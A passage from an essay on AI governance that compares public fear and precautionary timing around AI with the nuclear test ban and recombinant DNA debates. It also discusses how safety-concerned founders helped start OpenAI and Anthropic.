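The lesson about public fear holds so far. Hendrix found that in five national polls, 55 to 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Trade unions, religious groups and parents' organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping people in charge of AI. Yet the intrusions of 2026 frightened people without producing a slowdown. Strontium in milk led to a clear demand to stop open-air nuclear tests. People who fear AI want protection from unemployment, fraud, extinction and many other harms, and no single measure would protect them from all of these.

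American officials also worry that China will get ahead in AI, as Szilárd and his friends worried that Germany would get ahead on the bomb. This fear works in the opposite direction from fear of the technology itself. In the 1940s, fear of a rival influenced governments more than fear of the weapon did.

It may be too early to judge whether public pressure on AI companies will work. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came nine years after the Castle Bravo test, and for much of that time the protests seemed to be failing. Pressure on AI companies has been strong for only a few years, and a worse accident could quickly lead to legislation. But if Coxon's colleagues are right about the end of the decade, campaigners have less than nine years.

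### Waiting for clearer evidence

The lesson about timing partly reverses for AI, where the case for preparing before the evidence is complete is stronger than it was for fission or recombinant DNA. Physicists in 1940 and biologists in 1974 acted late and still reached their immediate goals, because they knew much more than earlier scientists had. Waiting was fairly safe because neither technology sped up its own development. If AI takes over much of AI research, the time between a clear warning and serious harm could shrink.

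Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, observes that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier upheaval, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, and expects the same for most uses of AI. Shortages of chips, energy and data may also keep progress gradual. But this record can't include an upheaval that nobody survived, so it is weak evidence about the worst case. Makrehchi also warns that AI carries extreme risks and that treaties may be too slow for it.

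Early action on AI also had a drawback that is less clear in the other cases. Altman co-founded OpenAI the same year he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence, and former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. People who worried early thus helped create two of the companies now racing to build the technology. Defenders of the two companies can reply that others would have built it anyway and taken less care, much as Wellerstein thinks some other part of the government would have set up a uranium committee without Einstein's letter. Nobody can test this directly. But the release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google and other large companies to move faster, so at least some of the acceleration probably came from a company founded partly out of concern about the danger.
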